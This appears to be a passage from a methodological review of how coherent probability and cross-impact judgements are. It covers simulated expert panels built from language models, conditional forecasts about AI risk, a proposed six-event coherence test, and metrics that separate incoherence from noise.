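Ross instead draws each score at random from a range around the judge's estimate, with a wider range where the judge was less confident. Ross applies this to 15 factors in the shift to low-carbon energy, using scores from a panel of language models acting as experts. With varied scores, 2.8 percent of 500 simulations ended with high emissions, compared with zero or nearly zero in the other sets of simulations. The sets differed in several ways, so Ross does not attribute the whole difference to uncertain scores. But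 an analyst who used only the central estimates could easily have missed the possibility of high emissions.

The reliability of even a stable result depends on how well the judge understands the system. The textbook describes CIB as a study of mental models of reality rather than of reality itself. A judge with a mistaken theory of regulation, for example, can produce a matrix with a single, robust solution.

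### When a scenario passes but makes no sense

CIB adds up each factor's influence separately, but some influences depend on a third factor. In the example, strict regulation gives frequent incidents a score of −2 whatever the pace of progress. Suppose regulation reduces incidents only when progress is slow, because fast progress makes the rules out of date before anyone can enforce them. The −2 should then be 0 when progress is fast. This raises the total for frequent incidents in the passing scenario to +1, so the scenario fails. It had passed only because the original matrix counted ineffective rules as reducing incidents.

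The textbook's remedy is to prepare a separate matrix for each state of the third factor. Here there would be one matrix for fast progress and one for slow progress, and no scenario would pass in either. But analysts first have to notice the dependence, and Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report that handling such cases properly takes substantial experience.

Additive scores are less restrictive than they look. If a treaty needs the support of two countries, each country's support can count as +1 and its opposition as −2, so that the total is positive only when both support it. But suppose AI companies relocate when exactly one of two countries has strict rules. Additive scores can represent this only with an extra factor, such as whether both countries have strict rules, which can cancel the push towards relocation when they do. Weimer-Jehle proves that, with enough extra factors and states,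 CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states. In practice, the judges have to supply more scores for each addition.

The test also doesn't show how a scenario comes about because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, CIB returns an end state instead of a sequence of events. Fast progress, strict regulation and rare incidents support each other once they are all in place, but no other scenario leads to this combination if all the failing factors change at once. A writer working on a story about 2032 still has to explain who passed the rules and why they did so before serious incidents occurred.

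These gaps are easy to miss because the output looks precise. In their review of 13 reports on the method, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite warnings about its "air of rigour" and about how the formal procedure can hide the worldviews of the people who filled in the matrix. A consensus score may come from a majority vote or from the most powerful person in the room, so some researchers analyse conflicting worldviews separately. The review also found that writing down the scores and the reasons for them lets outsiders challenge an assumption, and that in the few direct comparisons, CIB regularly produced futures that groups relying on intuition had missed.

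### Compatibility checks in morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is a simpler way to narrow down a list of scenarios. It also starts with factors and their states, but the judge decides only whether two states can exist together, and the analyst discards every scenario that contains an incompatible pair. Some versions use graded answers, such as the scale Salo and colleagues describe, which runs from −3 for two states that are very unlikely to occur together, through 0 for independent states, to 3 for states where one brings about the other.

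Suppose a judge of the three AI factors says that frequent incidents are incompatible with strict regulation and also with slow progress. This removes three of the eight scenarios. The five that remain include fast progress with loose regulation and frequent incidents, which CIB rejected. A compatibility check tests only whether the states could coexist, not whether the other factors would push regulation to change. It is therefore less likely to discard a dangerous but temporary situation, but it leaves more scenarios to examine.

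A scenario can pass every pairwise check and still be impossible. If three planned data centres each need half of a region's spare electricity, any two can go ahead, but not all three. Similarly, the forecasts for the three AI companies were coherent in pairs but not as a whole.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses morphological analysis and expert consultation to develop five scenarios. "The Plateau" combines a shortage of training data with unreliable AI agents, gradual adoption and falling investment. "Big AI" combines capable agents with American control of the chip supply, restrictions on open models and a few dominant companies. These combinations are plausible, but the events in each story must also be consistent over time. In one ending of "The Plateau", a company succeeds with a huge training run and a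 new training method, although the scenario began with the assumption that larger runs would bring little improvement. Checking pairs of states cannot establish whether this ending is believable, because that depends on what the new method could achieve.

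## Language models as the judges in cross-impact studies of AI futures

The energy scores that Ross varied at random came from language models acting as experts. Researchers have also used models as experts on AI risk, but mostly with questions whose answers could not contradict each other, so these studies show that models can fill in a matrix or a risk model, but not whether their answers are coherent.

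### A simulated workshop on Germany's energy transition

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five experts at a CIB workshop on Germany's energy transition to 2050. One expert covered policy. The others covered technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The workshop had five phases:

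1. Agree on the scope, the time horizon and the rules of discussion.
2. Choose the factors.
3. Define a few states for each factor, such as low, medium and high.
4. Score how each state of one factor affects each state of another, and give a confidence level for each score.
5. Set the starting scenario for 2025, rule out impossible combinations, and decide which factors can also change by chance.

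For each item, the model wrote out every expert's position, a discussion and one agreed answer with reasons. The prompt told the experts to be argumentative and not to converge too quickly. Ross and Ross gave the model the work in batches because the whole workshop was more text than it could take in at once.

The model selected 15 factors with three states each, including the strictness of climate policy and the role of hydrogen. That makes 210 ordered pairs of factors, each with nine combinations of states, for a total of 1,890 scores. The factors can combine into more than 14 million scenarios.

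Each score came with a confidence code from 1 to 5, which determined how much the score varied in the simulations. A code of 5 gave a standard deviation of 0.2, and a code of 1 gave 1.5. A score of +2 would therefore usually stay between 1.6 and 2.4 at the highest confidence, but could easily fall to 0.5 at the lowest. The model also set these ranges to widen over time, making them 50% wider by 2050.

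Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, the program drew a new set of scores and started from the 2025 scenario. It moved forward in five-year steps, updating the factors towards their best-supported states. It added random shocks and let a few factors, such as public acceptance, change by chance between steps. The output was the share of runs in which each state occurred in each period. Over time, more of the runs moved towards net-zero emissions.

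Another simulated panel, of ten "stakeholders", used these results to choose one pathway, and a further one, of three modelling experts, turned it into figures such as carbon prices. The chosen pathway reaches net zero, but Ross and Ross had told the stakeholders to prefer pathways that do so by 2050. Climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 in this pathway because of a chance move in that run; the scores did not require it.

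Ross and Ross do not compare the matrix with one from human experts, and they report only one workshop with one model. A second workshop might have produced different factors or scores. The 10,000 runs do not measure this variation, because they all start from the same 1,890 central scores. They reduce the sampling error on a share of 50 percent to about one percentage point.

The confidence codes are also untested. A simple check would be to repeat the scoring phase several times with the same factors. If scores with a code of 5 changed by much more than 0.2 between repeats, the model's stated confidence would be too high. Agreement among the five experts cannot replace this check, because one model wrote all their arguments in a shared conversation. Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the experts instead.

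### Simulated Delphi panels on AI

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and Dalkey and Helmer, who both later worked on cross-impact analysis, described it in a 1963 paper. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Such studies are too slow and expensive for risk models with hundreds of interdependent parameters, so researchers have tried using language models as panellists.

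*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applied the idea to the future of generative AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, played a facilitator and either 5 or 15 experts with randomly chosen nationalities and careers. The experts answered open questions and gave ratings from 1 to 5, which the facilitator used to write new questions. After five rounds, the facilitator summarised the discussion. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, but privacy in only two. Because the same model wrote everything, the recurring themes may reflect the model's tendencies as much as the future of AI. The study collected no probabilities, so its answers can't be tested for coherence.

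Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, did ask for probabilities in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their method divides the risk from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate how these figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. One risk model can take human experts a month of part-time work.

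For the simulated version, Murray and colleagues used a model to write profiles of five cybersecurity experts, including a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them. The estimating model takes on each profile in turn, analyses what the attackers' AI system could do, makes an estimate and reviews it for overconfidence and underconfidence. The final figure is the average of the five estimates. The human experts discuss their first estimates and then revise them, but the simulated experts each answer only once.

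A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compared simulated experts with nine human experts on a single risk model. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often expected AI to make much less difference, so their estimate of the total risk was lower. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about the most capable AI systems. With only nine human experts, the comparison does not show which group was closer to the truth.

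Murray and colleagues took AI systems with known results on two sets of cybersecurity problems, and had their simulated estimator judge each system's effect on risk from one set and then from the other. The paired estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and Murray and colleagues call the estimator "internally consistent" in this sense. This is useful evidence that the choice of test problems has little effect on the estimates, but it does not show that they are coherent, because it does not test them against the rules of probability.

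The step probabilities in a risk model like this cannot be incoherent. Each is conditional on the success of the earlier steps, and their product is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 give 0.12. Any other three numbers between 0 and 1 would also fit some distribution, because the researchers ask about each step once and in one direction. A conflict could appear only if they also asked for an overlapping probability, such as that of the whole attack, and the language model answered 0.20.

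*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, advises using simulated experts within a structured process such as Delphi. Such a process makes estimates easier to trace and challenge, but it reveals incoherence only if the questions overlap.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried a narrower role for models in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which includes a matrix rating how useful various government powers would be in different AI crises. The researchers wrote down their reasons and rated each case themselves, then piloted a model that rated the same written assessments. For larger panels, they suggest that people supply the arguments and a separate scorer, possibly a model, supplies the numbers. Differences in how people use the scale would then not look like disagreement. The same approach could work in a cross-impact study, where one expert's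 +2 may be another's +3.

### How people answered conditional questions about AI risk

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is a Forecasting Research Institute study of human conditional forecasts about AI risk. The researchers looked for events in the coming decades whose outcomes would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that they considered at least 10 percent likely and that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions.

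Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute answering each question. The researchers used these answers, along with judgements from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts each answered three or six questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts at 17 percent.

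McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. They measured uncertainty with entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when an event is certain or impossible and highest when p is 0.50. If U is extinction and C is the event in the question, the score is

[H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

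A score of 100 percent would mean that the answer settles whether extinction will happen.

A question about an unlikely event can still score highly. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be denying many people access to their money, the vote, housing or other basic services. A superforecaster gave this a probability of 0.5 percent, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if it happened. Half of this person's extinction risk therefore came from cases in which the event happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005), and the question scored 25 percent for them. The average score across all eight superforecasters was 3.55 percent, of which this person contributed about 3.1 points.

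Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). However, the ranking of individual questions is unreliable because there were so few forecasters.

The survey asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and the researchers calculated P(U|not C) from these. It prompted people to revise their answers if P(C) × P(U|C) was greater than P(U), which would make P(U|not C) negative. This check catches only gross errors. In the running example, if automated AI research (A) is the indicator and the limit on training runs (B) is the final outcome, the model's answers pass, because 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 is less than 0.20. By these answers, learning whether A happens would remove 22 percent of the uncertainty about B. But the model also gave P(B|not A) as 0.15, which implies that P(B) is 0.255. If the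 researchers had asked for P(B|not A) instead of P(B), the reduction in uncertainty would have been 11 percent. The survey could not detect this inconsistency, which doubles the question's apparent value.

In a later survey, the researchers asked the superforecasters about every combination of outcomes for four of the best questions. Seven people gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations and a probability of extinction given each one, which together define a full probability distribution over five events. The researchers made sure that the 16 probabilities added up to 100 percent, and each person could see their earlier answers. The forecasts were therefore coherent, but the survey could not show whether people would have been coherent without this help.

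The average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94 percent in this survey, up from 0.25 percent in the main survey. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent, while the other five had not changed theirs. Working through the combinations may have changed their minds, but so may news from the seven or more months between the surveys. A language model could answer both kinds of question with the same information, which would separate the effect of working through the combinations from the effect of news.

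The study also shows why the wording of a condition matters. The experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems denied people basic services. On the EA Forum, a discussion site, a reader asked why such a warning would not reduce the risk by leading governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have doubted that society would respond well to such a warning. In another of its studies, a similar group expected the risk to fall after warnings in which AI killed many people or caused great damage. McCaslin and colleagues had not limited the interviews to causal relationships, so an expert could also raise the estimate because the event would be evidence of a more dangerous world.

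### No published test for AI developments

A search of arXiv, a large preprint server, found no study that collects a full set of conditional forecasts about AI developments from a language model and tests whether a single probability distribution fits them. The search did not cover news, blogs or company reports, so someone may have run such a test less formally. Interest in conditional forecasts is growing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions and combining them with scenario planning.

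The closest published work tests other subjects or other kinds of question. *Dutch Books for Language Models* tests whole sets of forecasts, but its example concerns share returns. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ask a forecasting system related questions separately, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1 percent of the vote and whether the candidate will win by at least 5 percent. They cover opposites, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and cases where one event implies another, but not conditional forecasts. The consistency checks by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues include conditional forecasts, but they test questions in small groups, so they can miss conflicts like the one among the three companies.

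### A test with six events

The studies above contain the parts of a suitable test, but nobody appears to have combined them. The design below is one way to do so. It starts with six events, each of which counts as having happened if its condition is met at any time before the end of 2032.

| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| A: Automated research | A named expert panel judges that AI systems do more than half of the research work at the three AI companies with the largest research budgets |
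| B: Training limit | A treaty that caps the computing power used in a training run is in force in both the United States and China |
| C: Major accident | An accident caused by an AI system results in more than $1 billion in damages |
| D: Unemployment | The official US unemployment rate reaches 10 percent |
| E: Open models | A model that anyone can download is ranked first on a named index of AI capabilities |
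| F: Concentration | One company owns more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a named source |

The model forecasts the marginal probability of each of the six events. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of events, it also forecasts the probability of the second event if the first happens and if the first does not happen. This makes 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 questions.

Coherent answers to these 66 questions would all follow from 21 numbers, the six marginal probabilities and 15 pairwise joint probabilities, so the model could contradict itself in the other 45 answers. A linear program then searches for a probability distribution over all 64 complete scenarios.

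Each question goes into a separate session with the full definitions of the events it mentions. In the simulated workshop, by contrast, the model could see its earlier scores.

**Three wordings.** Every question has three versions, all with the evidential reading. For B given A, they could be:

- Suppose you learn from a completely reliable source that A happens, and you learn nothing else. What is the probability of B?
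- Of all the ways the future could go in which A happens, what share also include B?
- You will receive one true piece of information about the future: A happens. How likely is B?

If a conflict appears with only one version of a question, the wording is the likely cause. Asking the 66 questions in three versions, with five repeats of each version as in Lu's study, takes 990 sessions.

Every session includes the same short, dated summary of relevant facts, and the model cannot search the web. The system that Yuan and colleagues tested searches for news separately for each question, so two conflicting answers might come from different articles. The summary should leave out other people's forecasts, because a model could look coherent by copying them.

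The researchers also ask directly for a few joint forecasts, such as P(A and B) and P(A and B and C), but leave them out of the main test. They then check whether each one falls within the range the other answers allow. With the coherent forecasts used earlier for A, B and C, the probability of all three events had to be between 0.022 and 0.10. A direct answer of 0.15 would conflict with those forecasts, while an answer of 0.05 would fit them and add information that the pairwise questions cannot provide.

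A model asked for a joint probability may calculate it from other estimates rather than judge it separately. *Value Leakage* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2035 and come mainly from scaling up language models. The model estimated a probability of 0.45 for AGI by 2035 and 0.65 for the scaling route if AGI arrives, then multiplied them to get 0.29. Such an answer automatically satisfies the product rule within its own session. It can still conflict with marginal and conditional forecasts from other sessions, but agreement with them would show only that the model makes similar estimates each time. Researchers should therefore save any visible reasoning and report joint probabilities calculated this way separately.

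Answers from a human comparison group would show whether a given amount of incoherence is unusual. At three minutes each, the 66 questions would take just over three hours, which participants could spread over several weeks without seeing their earlier answers. Each person would get one randomly chosen wording of each question and the same background summary as the model. The group should be much larger than eight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, shows that large panels on AI are possible.

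People will still remember some of their answers, whereas a model in a fresh session has no access to its earlier ones. The researchers should therefore also run the model through all 66 questions in one conversation. Comparing the two versions would show how much the model benefits from seeing its previous answers, though neither matches the human conditions exactly.

The researchers must also test each person's forecasts before averaging them, because averages of coherent forecasts can be incoherent. Suppose one person gives 0.20 for both P(A) and P(B|A), which makes P(A and B) 0.04, and another gives 0.80 for both, which makes it 0.64. The average P(A and B) is 0.34, but the average P(A) times the average P(B|A) is 0.25, so the averages break the product rule. The same can happen when researchers average the answers of five simulated experts.

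## Measuring incoherence and separating it from noise

A test with six events would almost certainly find a model's answers incoherent, because coherence requires exact equalities and even slight variation in the answers will break them. That finding alone would mean little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on another. The two answers conflict, but this is no reason to discard the model. A useful measure has to show how large the conflicts are and how much of them is noise.

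Rounding alone could explain the incoherence in the running example. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, with P(A) = 0.276, P(B) = 0.224 and P(A and B) = 0.1315. The conditionals are then P(B|A) = 0.476, P(A|B) = 0.587 and P(B|not A) = 0.128. Rounding P(A), P(B) and the three conditionals to the nearest 5 percentage points gives 0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.15, which are the five incoherent answers in the example.

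Models often round coarsely when they state their confidence in answers to test questions. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a finding that most of these figures are multiples of 5. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values. Each model's three most common values made up more than 78 percent of its answers.

Asking for more decimal places helps only if the model uses them. The models in *Dutch Books for Language Models* had to give four, and rounding at that precision can create an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005. But a model can still give a round number such as 0.3000. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) instead averages over the digits a model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 distinct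 values, compared with at most 12 for ordinary stated confidence.

### Four measures of the same conflict

The arbitrage profit assumes that a bettor can buy and sell at fixed prices. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market maker, who accepts every trade but changes the price in response. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. (Either amount can be negative.) Their logarithmic arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices. For a forecaster who gives x to an event and y to its opposite, it is

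V = −2 ln[√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)]

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give a value of about 0.01. The trader earns this by moving the two prices to 0.45 and 0.55, and makes the same profit whether or not the event happens. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 give about 0.0001. A difference one-tenth as large gives about one-hundredth of the value, so small fluctuations add very little.

Their frequentist metric compares a conflict with the noise expected from sampling. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event happens. An estimate of a probability p then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so separate estimates for an event and its opposite will rarely add up to exactly 1. For such a pair, the metric is

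|x + y − 1| / √(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.143. Paleka and colleagues count anything above 0.129 as a violation, a level that a coherent forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about 1 percent of the time. The 400 is an assumption about acceptable noise, and they did not estimate it from any model's answers.

*Latent Coherence* uses the residual, which is the log-odds of a model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer implied by its other answers. For P(B) in the running example, the direct answer of 0.20 has log-odds of −1.386 and the implied answer of 0.255 has log-odds of −1.072, so the residual is −0.31. The minus sign means the direct answer is lower than the implied one.

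A conflict can be serious by one measure but not by another. The table shows all four measures for some examples, including the two earlier descriptions of one catastrophe, and uses the absolute value of the residual.

| Conflict | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic metric | Frequentist metric | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for an event, 0.60 for its opposite | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.41 |
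| 0.89 for an event, 0.01 for its opposite | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 2.50 |
| P(B) stated as 0.20, implied to be 0.255 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.106 | 0.31 |
| 0.002 and 0.010 for the same catastrophe | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.070 | 1.62 |

The arbitrage profit is the same for the first two conflicts because the probabilities in each add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.10. The other measures are much higher for the forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, which imply probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01 for the same outcome. Only the residual is high for the fivefold disagreement about the catastrophe.

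Even the residual may not show that disagreement. Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so *Latent Coherence* replaces every probability below 0.01 with 0.01 and every probability above 0.99 with 0.99. This changes 0.002 to 0.010 and removes the conflict. The choice of limit can also affect comparisons between models. Lowering the limit to 0.001 raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average residual from 0.26 to 0.37, which moved the model from just ahead of GLM 5.3 to clearly behind it. A study of rare AI risks would need a limit well below the probabilities being forecast.

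### Estimating the noise

The simplest way to measure noise is to ask the same question again. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average.

Li and colleagues asked every question twice to see how much of this was noise. For each pair of questions, they measured how much the total changed between the two rounds and divided by √2, because the difference between two independent measurements has √2 times the noise of one. The average was 0.013, roughly the violation a coherent system with Jev's noise would show. The actual violation was about five times as large, and averaging the two rounds reduced it only to 0.063. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports a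 similar result with GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging five repeats helped little because 95 percent of the answers were identical every time.

Repeating a question in the same words cannot show the effect of wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which described the same event, differed by 0.060 on average. This is almost as large as the violation, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording.

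*Latent Coherence* therefore asks a subset of its questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each check i then has three residuals. The residual with wording k is

r(i,k) = μ(i) + e(i,k)

where μ(i) is the check's true residual and e(i,k) is noise with variance σ². The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the variance of each check's three residuals, and average these variances over all n checks. This estimates σ².
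2. Average each check's three residuals to get r̄(i).
3. Calculate the persistent residual, √[(1/n) Σ r̄(i)² − σ²/3], or zero if the quantity in brackets is negative.

Subtracting σ²/3 is necessary because averaging three wordings reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. The average of three independent errors has variance σ²/3, so r̄(i)² would average σ²/3 even for a perfectly coherent model.

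Consider three invented models, each with two checks.

| Model | Check | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 1 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unstable | 2 | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Leaning | 1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Leaning | 2 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Uneven | 1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Uneven | 2 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

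With only the first wording, all three models would have an average absolute residual of 0.30. The unstable model has a noise variance of 0.09, and its residuals average zero across wordings, so its persistent residual is zero. The leaning and uneven models each have a noise variance of 0.01 and a persistent residual of √(0.09 − 0.01/3) = 0.29.

The persistent residual combines a lean shared by all the checks with a spread from one check to another:

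(persistent residual)² = lean² + spread²

The lean is the average of the true residuals, and the spread is their standard deviation. *Latent Coherence* estimates the spread from the variance of the averages r̄(i), again after subtracting σ²/3. The leaning model has a lean of −0.30 and no spread, so adding 0.30 to the log-odds of every direct answer would remove its persistent incoherence. The uneven model has no lean and a spread of 0.29. The same correction would remove the conflict in its first check but double the conflict in its second.

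Averaging over more wordings reduces the noise but not the persistent residual. In *Latent Coherence*, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual (0.26) and similar noise (standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.50), but their persistent residuals were 0.11 and 0.28. Averaging 25 wordings would reduce the noise to about 0.1 for both models. The estimates of the persistent residuals come from only 83 checks, and their 95 percent intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini). A coherent model can also get a positive estimate by chance, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. The study therefore treats incoherence as persistent only if the interval excludes zero.

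A persistent residual can have causes other than conflicting judgements. A model that rounds P(B) to 0.20 under every wording will have the same residual of −0.31 each time, and averaging will not remove it. The three wordings also share the phrase that introduces each condition, so if the model misread that phrase, the error would look like persistent incoherence.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) counts wording noise as incoherence, because it defines coherence to include giving the same probability in every wording, language and irrelevant context. This definition suits someone who asks a chatbot once and acts on the answer, since any noise in that answer affects what they do. But a research team that can ask in many wordings needs to separate the two, so that it knows how much incoherence will remain after averaging the answers.

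### Good scores from uninformative answers

A model can pass a coherence check merely because its answers are extreme. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used two-step factual questions, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birthplace. By the product rule, confidence in the whole answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. The paper compared three measures of confidence, including the model's stated confidence and how many of 16 runs gave the same answer.

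Stated confidence deviated from the product rule by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.257 for the counts. Confidence in the whole answer should also not exceed confidence in the second step given the first. Stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9 percent of questions, and the counts broke it on 31.0 percent.

Stated confidence did better because it was nearly always close to 1.0, and multiplying numbers close to 1.0 gives a result close to 1.0. It did badly on another check, which applied when the model gave different answers to one question in different runs. The model's stated confidence in those answers should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.06 on average because the model was almost certain of each. The counts always pass this check because shares of the same runs add up to 1. Their poor results on the other checks may not reflect incoherent beliefs, because the share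 of runs that give an answer can differ from the model's confidence in it, as Matta and colleagues note.

Probabilities near 0 have the same effect. If P(A) and P(B) are both 0.01, the joint forecast can only be between 0 and 0.01, so any answer in that range looks close to correct. *Latent Coherence* avoids this by using questions whose true probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9. Nobody knows the true probability of a training limit, but researchers can still compare two models on questions where both give similar answers, as Li and colleagues did.

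Constant answers are also hard to detect. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes their checks on opposites, paraphrases and the law of total probability. The same forecaster would get a perfect score on the 66 marginal and conditional questions of the six-event test, because the answers are consistent with six independent coin tosses. The direct joint questions would reveal the problem, because the forecaster would answer 0.50 for P(A and B) when its other answers imply 0.25.

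A model could pass even those checks by ignoring every condition, giving each event a single probability and multiplying these marginals to get joint forecasts. Its answers would be coherent, but they would imply that AI developments never affect one another. Researchers can detect this by reporting how far each model's conditionals differ from its marginals.

### Scores that depend on the researcher's choices

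Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a model tested on more events may look worse for that reason alone. *Dutch Books for Language Models* tests whether logical connections also matter by comparing two kinds of question set of the same size. Each set had four probabilities for one stock's return and four joint probabilities with another stock. In the linked sets, the joint probabilities covered all the ways that one of the four returns could occur, so they had to add up to its probability. In the dispersed sets, each joint probability involved a different one of the four returns, so no such sum applied. The arbitrage profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked sets than in the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a version with two days instead of two stocks, so the connections matter as well as the number of questions. An incoherence score that averages separate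 checks has the opposite weakness, because a researcher can lower it by adding easy checks.

The analyst must also choose a cut-off above which a conflict counts as a violation. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score of 0.01, which corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning the presidency. They say they had to pick some value. By their cut-offs, the conflict over P(B) in the running example is not a violation on either metric, with scores of 0.004 and 0.106. This is reasonable if rounding caused the conflict, but someone using the forecasts would still have to choose between 0.20 and 0.255 for P(B).

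A cut-off can even reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues also tested the probabilities stated by a language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its probabilities for a label and its opposite had a sum more than 0.1 away from 1 in 11.9 percent of pairs, compared with 19.0 percent for Jev, so Qwen was more coherent by that count. But Qwen's average violation was 0.122, almost twice Jev's 0.064, because its violations were much larger when they occurred.

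## How incoherent current language models are

The comparison of Jev with Qwen is one of several tests published in the second half of 2026. In these, the strongest models' answers usually followed simple rules about one or two events. Conflicts were larger when more events were connected and when the evidence was in words instead of numbers.

### An event and its opposite

A coherent joint forecast P(A and B) cannot be higher than P(A). In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule on questions in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent. The rule is easy to satisfy, however, since any joint forecast between 0 and P(A) passes.

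A more demanding rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to exactly 1. Li and colleagues tested this with 160 items, each of which belonged to exactly one of three categories. In 100 items, one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were extracts from medical papers that supported answering a research question with yes, no or maybe. The sum of Qwen's token probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, compared with 0.122 for its stated probabilities and 0.064 for Jev's. In 196 of 480 pairs of questions, the token probabilities favoured "no" both when Qwen was asked whether a category applied and when it was asked whether the category did not apply. Qwen is a fairly small model and ran with its reasoning switched off, so these figures may not hold for larger models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied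 the same rule almost perfectly.

Jev made larger errors when it was uncertain. They averaged 0.018 when it gave a category a probability of at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, but 0.142 when it gave one between 0.30 and 0.70. Extreme probabilities leave less room for error, but the difference remained on the log-odds scale. In the running example, the model's answers for P(B|A) and P(A|B), 0.50 and 0.60, are both in the uncertain range.

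Errors can be larger on real forecasting questions. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions written by another model. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 1 by 0.22 (the root-mean-square error). Most of this error was noise, because averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76 percent. If the runs are independent, averaging removes nine-tenths of the squared error due to noise, so noise made up about 85 percent of the total squared error.

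### Three or more outcomes

A small bias in each probability can add up when there are more outcomes. Exactly one of three categories applies to each item that Li and colleagues used, so a coherent system's three probabilities must add up to 1, an average of one third each. Jev's probabilities averaged 0.380, so they added up to 1.14 on average, and their total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The average excess of 0.047 per category counts three times in this total, but only once in the test of a category and its opposite. Qwen's token probabilities were too low, adding up to 0.71 on average.

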